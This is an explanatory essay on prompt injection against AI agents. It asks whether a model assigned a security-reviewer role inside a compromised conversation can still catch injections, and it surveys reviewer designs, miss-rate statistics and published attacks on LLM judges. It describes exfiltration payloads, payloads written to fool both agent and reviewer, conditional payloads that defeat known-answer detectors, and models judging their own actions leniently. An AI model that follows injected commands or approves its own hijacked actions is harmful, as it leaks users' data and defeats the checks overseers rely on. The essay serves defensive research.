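# Can a model told to act as a security reviewer resist injections already in its context?

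## What an in-context reviewer is and what independence would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The attacker places text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and words it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The attack matters most for agents, which are models that can also run commands, send messages and move files. One safeguard that is easy to add is to ask the same model, in the same conversation, to act as a security reviewer and check what it has read or is about to do. However, injected text that is already influencing the model may continue to do so after the model changes roles.

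Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe a typical case in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They gave an agent a command line and a local file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, disguised as a user request, to upload the file to an outside server. With this plain version, most of the OpenAI models they tried uploaded the file in 0 to 2% of attempts, though the small open model gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the style of the model's own thinking, the rate rose to between 56 and 70% on every model. Suppose the agent has drafted the upload command, and the developer's software holds it back and prompts the agent to judge, as a security reviewer, whether its next step is safe. The same model that drafted the command then answers, with the page still in its context.

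The *payload* is the hidden command. A model's *context* is all the text it can draw on when it produces its next words. A *compromised context* is one that contains a payload, whether or not the model has obeyed it. An *in-context reviewer* is a model that checks its own inputs or actions from inside the same conversation.

### One stream of tokens

The flaw is hard to remove because an LLM doesn't enforce a distinction between instructions and data. David C explains this for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries that mark the form's contents as data, which the database never runs. An LLM has no equivalent protection, because it just predicts the next token (a word or a fragment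 of one) from all the text so far. In David C's example, a candidate adds hidden text to a CV asking for approval, and the model a recruiter uses to score CVs may treat that text as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the attack on web agents to the same cause, since their developers' instructions and third-party data are mixed in one natural-language context.

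Developers do label text by its source. The usual labels are *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person's requests, *assistant* for the model's replies, and *tool* for the results of a web fetch, a file read or another program. Reasoning models have another label for their private reasoning. The labels also rank the text by authority. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

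A label, though, is also text. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers encode a multi-turn conversation as a single token sequence, and how they had to choose the separators and the way to mark each speaker. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), different model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens. Software inserts these markers, so an outsider usually cannot, but their authority comes only from training. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label.

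The reviewer's instruction is subject to the same conditions. It may arrive in a system or user message, which gives it high priority, but it is still a sequence of tokens added to the same context, some way after the payload.

### What a later instruction can change

Most chat models are *decoders*, which process text from left to right. For each token, the model computes an internal representation, a long list of numbers, from that token and everything before it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this as *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), meaning that the state at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*. By the time the reviewer's instruction arrives, the model has already computed its representation of the web page while processing it as something to summarise. The new instruction cannot change those numbers, and recomputing them would give the same result.

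The instruction can change how later tokens use the tokens that came before it. A decoder moves information between positions through *attention*. Each new token gives every earlier token a weight and takes in a weighted mix of what those tokens hold. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) formalize this in *Lend Me Your Eyes* for a text followed by a question. The text's contribution to one attention head (one of many such mixing units in a layer) is Σ αⱼ(*x*, *q*) · *v*ⱼ(*x*), where *x* is the text, *q* the question, *v*ⱼ the content stored at token *j* and αⱼ the weight on it. Because *v*ⱼ depends only on the text, the question can change the weights but not the stored content.

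Those attention weights can change a good deal with the question asked. Luo and Chatziafratis gave models a customer's complaint about exchange rates and found that attention settled on different words when they asked what the customer felt than when they asked what the customer needed. In every instruction-tuned model they examined, the shift was close to zero through the first half of the network and rose somewhere between 40 and 70% of its depth. The shift was much smaller in models without instruction tuning. An instruction to act as a security reviewer may therefore direct attention to the odd command in the middle of the page, and to the mismatch between an upload and a request for a summary. Whether that effect is strong enough to counter a payload that also influences attention is an empirical question.

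If the reviewer role comes at the start of a new call, the model represents "you are a security reviewer" before it has seen any untrusted text, and then represents the page in light of that role. In the compromised conversation, it represents the page first, so its reading of the reviewer's instruction can depend on the payload. This difference follows directly from Ok and Lee's formula, but the formula doesn't show how much it matters for security.

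Ok and Lee measured how much order can matter for reading comprehension. They gave 21 decoder models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, but 54.5% when it came after the question and options. The second score was nearly as low as with no passage, because the models had represented the options before seeing the passage. Models that read in both directions showed almost no gap. The in-context reviewer's case is different, since it sees a page followed by a question about it, which is the order that worked well. But the experiment shows that accuracy can drop sharply when information arrives too late to shape a representation, even if the model has access to everything when it answers.

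Models can recover part of the loss by going over the material again. In Ok and Lee's tests, repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning cut it from 11.8 points to 2.0. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice. Performance improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. With reasoning switched on, the gain mostly vanished, probably because reasoning often starts by restating the prompt. A reviewer that quotes and discusses the suspicious passage therefore produces a new copy, which the model processes after reading the reviewer's role. This is the best mechanical argument for in-context review, although the context then holds both the original payload and the copy.

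No instruction, early or late, undoes an action. If the upload ran before the question came, the secrets are gone.

### Five arrangements

Developers use "security review" for quite different set-ups. For instance, Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced a command that runs a security-focused prompt from the terminal to look for vulnerabilities in a programmer's code. The command does not check whether an injection has hijacked the agent. This section distinguishes five arrangements for that check.

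*Review in the same turn* puts the check and the task into a single reply. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested one such instruction, which told the model to look through its context for claims of raised permissions, report whether they seemed authentic or fabricated, and then carry on with the user's request. The experimenters scored whether the analysis flagged the false claim separately from whether the reply called the tool that deletes all files. Separate scores are useful because a model can describe an attack correctly and then carry it out in the next line. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compared a shorter self-check of the same sort with splitting the work between separate contexts.

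*Review in the next turn* lets the agent act or propose an action first, then asks about it in a new message. The opening case works this way, as does one configuration in *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use outside tools. In that configuration, the model reflects in writing on everything it has done so far before it picks its next action, and the software adds the reflection to the context for the following turn. A good reflection can protect later steps, but a bad one adds more text that favours the attacker, written in the model's own words.

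*Fresh context with everything shown* means starting a new conversation, giving the model the reviewer role at the top, and then showing it the record, including the payload. OpenAI's *Auto-review* comes close to this. When Codex, the company's coding agent, wants to act outside its restricted workspace, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI justifies the split by saying that training pushes the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval check as another obstacle. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also gives a new model call the role of security analyst, and it wraps each piece of retrieved data in tags that name its source. The reviewer still reads the payload, but as labeled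 evidence to examine.

*Filtered context* withholds the untrusted text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in commercial use, in which a reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the web pages and files the agent has read. It also removes the agent's own prose, to keep the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the agent's secrets to some address, and the agent tries to do it. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it does see the agent sending secrets to a stranger when the user didn't ask for that, which is usually enough to catch the attack. However, filtering also hides where the agent got its information. When the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query result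 or made it up. Some injected text can also get past the filter, because the arguments of a tool call can contain words the attacker chose.

A *different model* has different weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can be used with any of the contexts above. People nearly always give it a fresh context too, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. Song (2026) compared reviewers of code and documents in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and notes that every cross-model condition in the study also had a new context, so the experiment could not show how the two changes interact. A different model may also make many of the same mistakes as the first.

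### Independence as a conditional miss rate

Song defines independence by how the reviewer is built. A reviewer has context independence if its findings depend only on the work under review, not on the conversation that produced it. An in-context reviewer automatically fails that standard, which would leave little to investigate. Anthropic documents a similar design for its code-security plugin, which sends changes to a separate call with a fresh context so that the instance that wrote the code does not grade itself.

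A measurable definition of independence is more useful to a defender. A reviewer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it passes, and its *conditional miss rate* is the same share counted only over runs in which the payload hijacked the agent. The reviewer is independent of the hijacking if it misses as often in those runs as in comparable runs where the agent resisted. If *H* means "the payload hijacked the agent" and *M* means "the reviewer missed it", independence means P(*M* | *H*) = P(*M* | not *H*). The chance that an attack gets past both agent and reviewer is P(*H*) × P(*M* | *H*). Replacing P(*M* | *H*) with the reviewer's ordinary miss rate is safe only if the reviewer is independent.

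An invented example shows how wrong the shortcut can be. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages that all carry injections and obeys the injections on 100 of those pages. After each page, a reviewer must say whether it contained an attack. Three possible reviewers each miss 10% of the attacks that the agent resisted, and differ only on the runs where the agent obeyed.

| Reviewer | Misses in 900 resisted runs | Misses in 100 hijacked runs | Miss rate over all 1,000 |
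|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% whatever happened to the agent | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Misses 60% of hijacked runs | 90 | 60 | 15% |
| Always shares the agent's error | 90 | 100 | 19% |

The worst reviewer lets through ten times as many working attacks as the best and adds no protection, yet the last column makes it look about half as good. A test that pools all injected pages can hide this almost completely, because the agent would have ignored most of those pages anyway.

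A reviewer can be independent without being accurate. One that missed 60% of attacks on every run, whether or not the agent was hijacked, would be perfectly independent and would still pass 60 working attacks, as many as the middle reviewer in the table. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors close to this. They were small models built to detect injections, and the paper also ran the injections against live models to see which ones worked. The detectors missed from 1 to 97% of injections, depending on the type of attack. The injections they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so whether a detector caught an attack had little to do with whether a model fell for it. The detectors were therefore independent in the sense used here, yet they let through most of the attacks that succeeded. Such a detector needs to be more accurate, while a reviewer that is accurate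 until the agent is hijacked needs to run outside the agent's context.

A dependent reviewer can also be well worth having. The middle one stops 40 attacks that would otherwise have gone through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives counts for a real case, with people in place of the agent. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests, and 910 approved it. The company's automated reviewer judged the same commands. It missed 110 of the 910 that people had approved (12%) and 6 of the 143 that people had caught (4%). On these figures, the reviewer was about three times as likely to miss a command that a person had approved as one that a person had caught, though six misses is a small number to base that ratio on. It also blocked 800 commands that people had approved.

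Nobody in that study shared a context with the reviewer, so if the pattern is real, the errors must be correlated for some other reason. The most likely explanation is that some commands look more innocent than others to both people and models. The same will happen with injections, because a subtle payload is both more likely to hijack an agent and harder for any reviewer to spot. A high conditional miss rate therefore doesn't prove that the compromised context caused the misses. To show that, an experimenter has to give the same hijacked runs to the same model in a fresh context and see whether it catches more of them. If the reviewer is judging actions, an agent that resisted the payload has taken no harmful action for the reviewer to miss, so the experimenter has to plant an identical action in a clean conversation for comparison.

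The miss rate also has to be reported with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, hijacked or not, and is useless. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The filtered reviewer in Claude Code works in two stages, and Anthropic reports both rates for each. The first stage, a quick filter told to lean towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real dangerous ones, which came from overeager agents and not from injections. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The two stages receive identical input apart from their final instruction, and telling a model to "act as a security reviewer" might have much the same effect as telling it to lean towards blocking. If the role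 only makes a model warier of everything, it will miss less and raise more false alarms without getting better at telling an attack from an ordinary page.

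## Three answers and the case for each

People who build and attack these systems disagree about whether a reviewer role makes a model more independent. Some say it doesn't, because the reviewer is the same kind of model reading the same payload. Others say it helps somewhat, because judging a text is a different task from acting on it. Still others think the role hardly matters and that independence depends on what the reviewer sees. Most of them were writing about similar setups, such as a separate model call that screens text for injections, rather than an in-context reviewer. Their arguments therefore need some adjusting before they apply to a model that has already read the page and may have obeyed it.

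### The role gives no independence

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in his blog series *Prompt injection*. In the same post, he discussed a prompt that asks a model whether an injection has taken place. He also described a successful counter-attack by Marco Buono, in which the injected text had one sentence for the model doing the task and another telling the detector to report that nothing had happened.

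Five days later, Willison (2022) made the general case in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, which considers three proposals: use a model to check the incoming text, use a model to check the output, or move the developer's instruction after the untrusted text. An in-context reviewer combines the last two, because its instruction comes late and asks for a verdict. Willison objected that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough for security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Nobody can confirm that a patch has closed the gap, either. A failed defence against SQL injection is a programmer's mistake with a known fix, but when a model misses an injection, the developer can only reword the prompt and hope, then start again with the next version of the model.

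The chance that an attack gets past both agent and reviewer also varies by payload. A benchmark averages that chance over a fixed set of payloads, but an attacker searches for the payload most likely to succeed and needs only one that works. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300.

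In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) apply this to models that check other models. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. Their premise is that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on the same type of model is vulnerable too, and they report getting past the judges in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit with text aimed at both the judge and the agent. The text that fools the judge need not be the text that hijacks the agent, but the argument still holds because an attacker can put both in one payload, as Buono did.

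An in-context reviewer looks like an easier target than the separate judge that McCauley and Schulz attacked. The reviewer reads the same copy of the payload as the agent, and it may also see the agent's reasoning for the harmful action. If the developer always asks the same review question, the attacker can prepare for it.

Lakera, another security company, adds that when a judge wrongly approves something, the system keeps running and the logs look normal, so nobody investigates until data leaks. Lakera recommends its own product, a set of classifiers trained to recognise attacks, which don't follow instructions and so can't be manipulated in the same way. It would still use language models to interpret policy and enforce custom rules, but only in addition to the classifiers.

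The vendors' obvious commercial interest is a reason to doubt their products more than their account of the problem. The purpose-built detectors that Biswas tested missed nearly all of some kinds of attack. Critics of the vendors also agree with much of the vendors' account. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise high catch rates. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, argues that such products don't work and that there are far too many possible attacks to test them all.

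Willison argued in 2022 that more AI is the wrong approach, but now claims only that it provides no guarantee. In June 2026, Willison wrote in posts tagged "prompt-injection" that the labs' efforts to train models against injection appear to make attacks much harder. In an August post, Willison accepted that Anthropic's automated reviewer is better than asking people to approve every action, but asked for more independent confirmation of the company's results. Willison still wouldn't rely on the training or the reviewer where an attack could do irreversible damage, and would rather limit what the agent can reach.

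On this view, a reviewer may do well against familiar payloads, but its conditional miss rate will approach 100% once attackers tailor their injections to it.

### The role gives some independence

A model can recognise a trick that it would have fallen for. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) used this in *LLM Self Defense* to defend against jailbreaks, in which the user talks a model into writing something harmful. Models learn to continue text coherently, so an answer that opens by agreeing to a harmful request tends to go on agreeing. To remove that pressure, Phute and colleagues showed the finished text to a model and asked separately whether it was harmful. The question worked better after the text than before it, mainly because one of the models raised fewer false alarms. An in-context reviewer also gets the text first and the question second. But the reviewer in the study worked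 in a new conversation and saw only the output, not the prompt that had produced it.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to prompt injection in *PromptArmor*. A model screens each tool result, and software deletes whatever the model flags before the agent reads the rest. The screening model can be the same one that runs the agent. Shi and colleagues argue that a model can be vulnerable to injections as an agent and still be good at detecting them when asked. Injected text often contains instructions where the model would expect data, and those instructions are usually unrelated to the user's request. A model can detect both signs, but it may not check for them while working on a task as an agent.

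They blame earlier failures on weaker models and careless prompts. If they are right, detection should improve with each generation of models, and a specific question should work better than a general instruction to be careful. Zabihi (2025), who runs the security company Superagent, makes a similar case in a reply to Willison, calling Willison's scepticism mostly right for 2022 but out of date. But one of the early failures Zabihi lists is GPT-3 with a system prompt telling it to act as a filter. Attackers beat it with the same tricks they used on the target. That setup is close to assigning a reviewer role and nothing more, so even Zabihi, who defends AI guards, gives the role itself little credit.

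*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best argument for keeping the check inside the agent's context. Its system writes the opening words of the model's reasoning so that the model starts by listing the instructions it intends to follow, then makes the model go over the list again before answering. Ordinary software matches each instruction to the part of the context it came from. If an instruction came from a web page or another untrusted source, the software either asks the user or masks the passage and runs the model again.

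This design can work even if the model notices nothing wrong and intends to obey the payload, as long as it lists the payload among its instructions. Kang and colleagues argue that a model reports its intentions more faithfully in the context where it will act on them, and that a detector with a different prompt or different weights is at a disadvantage. They also expect the method to catch an attacker who tells the model to leave the payload off the list, because the model should list that order too, as an instruction it intends to follow. But a model that obeyed the order completely might list neither the order nor the payload.

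A check in the same context also has to come before the model's response to the injection is settled. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that when agents reason before acting, whether they follow an injection is settled during that reasoning, not when they read it. A well-timed question could therefore come before that point. But the paper concludes that using this window takes strong monitors or simulated actions, which is much more than a change of role.

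Training might make the check more dependable. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an expert model writes the reasoning an agent should have used at each step of an attacked conversation. It restates the user's goal, points out the injection and explains why the safe action is better. The agent then trains on these examples. The expert has an advantage, however, because the researchers tell it where the injection is. The method assumes that an agent can learn to recognise an attack in its own context, not that any agent will do so when asked.

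Even an unreliable check may be worth having. Anthropic says its own reviewer "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and Willison allowed in 2022 that a defence that works 95% of the time might be good enough for some applications. The disagreement is mostly about what attackers can do. An attacker who can test payloads privately against a copy of the system will probably get one past the check, but one who plants a page and waits for unknown agents to read it has fewer chances to learn from failure. A payload is also harder to write if it must work on both the agent and the reviewer. Operators can also respond to attacks, and Willison welcomed OpenAI's plan to look for new ones across all its users, since it should leave an attacker less time to exploit a successful payload.

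On this view, an in-context reviewer misses more attacks when the agent has been hijacked, but it still catches a useful share of them.

### Independence comes from what the reviewer sees

A model told to act as a security reviewer still has the payload in its context, along with whatever the agent wrote in favour of the action, and the action still appears as something the model itself did. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate an action as safer when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it wrote the action had little effect, and asking for a fair or objective judgement also made little difference in new conversations. They did not test a security-reviewer role, but their results suggest that telling a model who it is may affect its judgement less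 than where the action appears.

They suggest that the bias is a side effect of training models to behave like coherent agents. It can occur without an attacker or a model that is trying to deceive anyone. If they are right, the payload may influence an in-context reviewer's verdict, and the reviewer may separately be lenient because the action looks like its own. That leniency could help a payload succeed even if it never mentions a reviewer, provided it gets the agent to act.

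Khullar and colleagues say developers are tempted to ask in the same conversation anyway because a follow-up question is easy to add and takes little extra compute, since the model doesn't have to process the conversation again. They recommend moving the record and the proposed action into a new context. This should reduce the leniency, but the reviewer still sees the payload. They add that developers who test a reviewer only on prepared examples may never see the problem, because it is often much weaker when the action came from somewhere else.

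Anthropic goes further by also withholding the untrusted text and the agent's own prose, so that its reviewer judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic and Khullar and colleagues are not fully independent sources, since Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote the paper and the company's post thanks him. But Google reached a similar design for its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a critic that checks each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic sees only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so Parker says a page cannot poison it directly. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the agent, but says it also has the simpler job of approving or rejecting actions. Google built both the critic and the agent with its Gemini models, so the design relies on giving the critic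 different information rather than using an unrelated model.

The critic can still be influenced indirectly, because the agent has read the page and chooses the action that the critic sees. An attacker can look for a harmful action that seems to fit the user's request. Anthropic acknowledges the same risk for its own reviewer, so its system also scans incoming text and adds a warning to the agent's context when something looks like an injection. That warning helps only if a model can still act on advice about a payload while reading it, so Anthropic's design also relies partly on the case for partial independence.

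Separation can also make the reviewer miss attacks because it has less context. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious, but the command to run it looks like routine setup. A reviewer free of the payload's influence could still approve the command, because nothing in its context shows what the tool does. More context might help, but it would also give the attacker more ways to influence the reviewer.

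### Where the views part

It would also help to decide between the views if the model reviewed the same hijacked runs twice, once in the compromised conversation and once in a new one where the payload is still visible. The new conversation should help very little if shared weights are the problem, but a lot if the conversation itself biases the model. Removing the payload from the new conversation then tests whether reading it also did damage. These tests depend on the attackers, because a reviewer that does well against stock payloads fits every view. A fair test of the case for no independence therefore needs payloads written by someone who knows about the reviewer.

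Kang et al. and Khullar et al. ask the model for different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other about context. A model that still has the context that led it to an action may be best placed to report what it is about to do, but badly placed to judge whether the action is safe, which is what a model told to act as a security reviewer has to do.

The table gives each view's predictions, some of which go beyond what the view's holders have written. For example, Lakera says that developers are letting models "grade their own homework", but it means that the judge and the agent share a weakness, not that a model favours its own work.

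| Question | No independence | Partial independence | Independence from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do payloads steer judges? | Yes, once attackers write for the judge too | Sometimes, but less often than they steer agents | Yes if the judge reads them, much less if it doesn't |
| Does asking reveal the injection? | Only when the attacker hasn't prepared for the question | Often, even when the model would have obeyed | More reliably in a new conversation than in the compromised one |
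| Do models spare their own actions? | Possibly, but shared weaknesses matter more | Somewhat, though a direct question still catches many bad actions | Yes, when the conversation presents the action as the model's own |
| Does a role prompt change judgement? | Not against an attacker who expects it | Yes, especially if it asks something specific | Very little while the context stays the same |
| What does separation add? | Little, if a similar model still reads the payload | Some accuracy, at the cost of useful context | Most of the independence a reviewer can have |

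## Can injected text steer a model that is asked to judge it?

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores, compares or approves text or actions. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter harmful content and supply rewards during training. Researchers have been attacking judges since at least 2024, and in most of these attacks the judge starts a new conversation and reads the attacker's text only as material to assess. It has no earlier task to finish or actions of its own to defend. If a payload can steer a judge under those conditions, giving a model the job of reviewing is not enough to protect it.

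*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works on judges and security and reviewed 45 in detail. It describes a judge as a function, *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), where *X* is the material to judge, *C* is the judge's instructions and criteria, and *R* is the verdict. An attacker usually controls only part of *X*, but the judge can still treat a sentence in *X* as part of *C*.

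Two attacks from 2024 showed that injected text can steer a judge. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina and colleagues used a small open model to search for phrases, some only four words long, that would raise the score of any text they were added to. The same phrases made larger models, including GPT-3.5, give top marks regardless of quality. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored one at a time. JudgeDeceiver, whose lead author is a different Shi from PromptArmor's, further automated the search for a string that would make the judge pick the attacker's answer wherever that answer appeared in the list, while still reading naturally enough to avoid filters. It succeeded in 89 to 99% of attempts on four open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten payload. Strings built on Llama 3 8B also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet (88%) and GPT-4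 (79%), so the attacker didn't need access to the target.

### Payloads that command a verdict

In 2025, Maloyan and Namiot tested five models as judges on four tasks, such as comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code. Maloyan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives more detailed results, with 200 trials for each model and attack. Its main figures match those of the 2025 paper, so it appears to describe the same experiment. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or changed which answer the judge preferred.

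| Judge | Plain command | Rare words, then a command | Misleading context, then a command | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The adaptive search repeatedly rewrites a payload by swapping words and paraphrasing, and keeps the versions that work best. Its success rate against GPT-4 was 13 percentage points higher than the plain command's.

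Maloyan concludes that the Gemma family was highly vulnerable regardless of size. The table supports this for misleading context and adaptive search, where the 4B and 27B models differ by less than two points. Against the plain command and the rare words, however, the larger model did better by 9.2 and 6.8 points. Those gaps could be random, since Maloyan estimates that the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The larger Gemma may resist crude commands somewhat better, but it showed no clear advantage against a payload tuned to beat it. Two models are too few to show a trend. The smallest judge in the test, Llama 3.2 3B, did 14 points better than the 27B Gemma under adaptive search, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size.

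Success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried 15 attacks on judges, using deliberately poor answers. The strongest attack was a fixed template that combined several older tricks, such as pretending that the judge's task was already finished. When the judge scored translations one at a time, this attack succeeded 94.55% of the time, but that figure counts any rise in score that the content didn't justify, even one too small to change a decision. When the judge had to choose between the poor translation and a correct one, it failed to choose the correct one 51.06% of the time. Some of those failures were ordinary mistakes, but the judge still did no better under attack than guessing. Choosing between two answers is also closer to a security reviewer's task, which is to approve or block an action.

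The judges' failure rate also depended on the task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the judges failed to choose the better answer in 74% of comparisons of code summaries, but in only 28 to 31% of those on logic, mathematics and factual recall. Li, Xu and colleagues think that clear standards of correctness leave less room for manipulation. If so, a reviewer should be harder to mislead when asked a narrow question, such as whether the user asked for an upload, than when asked a broad one, such as whether the upload is safe.

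Injected text can still steer a model when the right answer is clear. *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on PDF files containing sums as easy as 1 + 2. Some files also contained an instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer. On one true-or-false item, GPT-4o answered correctly without the instruction and gave the planted wrong answer with it, whether the instruction was in visible black or invisible white text. GPT-4o can add one and two, so the payload must have replaced the task rather than confused the model about the answer. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports a similar result for a more realistic judging task, the review of scientific papers. One model gave the result the attacker wanted in 3% of cases without a payload and in every case under each of six simple attacks.

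Most of these models are now old, and plain commands have since become less effective. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes a test in which five models wrote compliance documents from material that contained injections. Payloads that tried to override the model's instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, but worked on GPT-4o in 30% of trials. Payloads that tried to falsify the document's content worked on Claude in 45% of trials and on GPT-4o in all of them. This suggests that a model can resist injected commands without resisting false information equally well, though the models in this test were writing documents rather than judging them.

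### Content that shifts a verdict without a command

A payload can also change a verdict without containing any instructions for the judge. Suppose a web page describes the attacker's server as the company's backup service. A reviewer that treats this as true may approve an upload to the server, even if it would refuse any order to approve. Maloyan separates "instruction attacks" from "content attacks" for this reason, but both content attacks in the table also end in a command, so we can't tell from them how much effect the content had by itself.

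*Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives cleaner evidence by comparing two web-browsing agents, both built on GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks such as booking and shopping. One agent had instructions to write its reasoning in confident language and play down any problems. The two agents completed nearly the same number of tasks, but a judge that saw their actions, reasoning and screenshots credited the confident one with substantially more successes. An in-context reviewer faces the same risk, because an agent convinced by injected text may describe an upload as routine.

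Some of the text that misleads judges has almost no meaning. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, asked judges to check answers to problems with known solutions. Up to 80 or 90% of the time, the judges accepted an answer that was only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that normally opens a line of reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude 4 were among the judges affected. The judge probably solves the problem itself and then credits the empty answer with the solution, which larger models did more often. Wei and colleagues inserted emojis into harmful text, which breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. Ten safety judges then flagged 12% less of the harmful text on average, and the share that ShieldLM flagged fell from 71.9% to 3.5% under one jailbreak.

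A judge's written reasoning may not reveal that injected text influenced its verdict, so a developer cannot rule out that influence because the explanation looks sensible. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges made 18,240 judgments of 1,520 responses. In some conditions, the system prompt included a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under evaluation. With that sentence present, the rate at which judges detected unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, a 30% relative drop. Their reasoning never mentioned the sentence. An outside attacker normally can't write to the system prompt, so the same words on a web page might have less effect.

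### Known-answer detection

Another approach, *known-answer detection*, tests whether the suspect text hijacks a model instead of asking the model for an opinion. The detecting model *g* is given a harmless task *s*(*k*), such as repeating a random secret string *k*, followed by the suspect text *x*. If the model does something other than return *k*, the text has presumably hijacked it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines *x* as clean if *g*(*s*(*k*) ‖ *x*) = *k*, where ‖ means that one text follows the other, and as contaminated otherwise.

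The method uses the model's weakness to detect injections, so a model that is easier to hijack gives a clearer signal. DataSentinel therefore trains the detecting model to be more vulnerable to injection, and reports near-perfect accuracy against existing attacks.

Choudhary and colleagues defeated the method with a conditional payload. The payload is in the same context as the set task, so it can refer to that task. It tells the model to complete the set task if there is one, and otherwise to do what the attacker wants. The detecting model finds a set task and returns the string, so the text passes. The agent then reads the same text without a set task and follows the attacker's instructions. Detection fell to as low as 1.5%, and the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time, without access to the model's weights or an automated search. The specially trained detectors did worst, because a model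 trained to follow injected instructions also follows the one to complete the set task.

An attacker could write a similar payload for an in-context reviewer, with one behaviour for the task and another for when the review question appears. That payload might be less reliable than it is against known-answer detection, which checks only whether the string came back. Known-answer detection therefore catches an ordinary payload only if the model obeys it, and fails if the model obeys a conditional one. A model asked for its opinion can read the conditional instruction and report it as suspicious, but this is not guaranteed. McCauley and Schulz used one input to defeat both a model and its judge.

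### Detectors under fixed and adaptive attacks

Changing the judge's prompt, the simplest defence, made little difference in tests by Li, Xu and colleagues. Attacks on judges of translations succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence, 64% when the judge's task was repeated after the untrusted text, 62% when a warning was added, and 61% when the untrusted text was marked off. A separate call asking a model whether the text contained an attack cut the rate to 27%, but it also rejected a third of harmless inputs, and the results varied widely between languages. An in-context reviewer resembles the separate call because it is asked directly about an attack, but it also resembles the repeated task because that instruction comes late in the same context.

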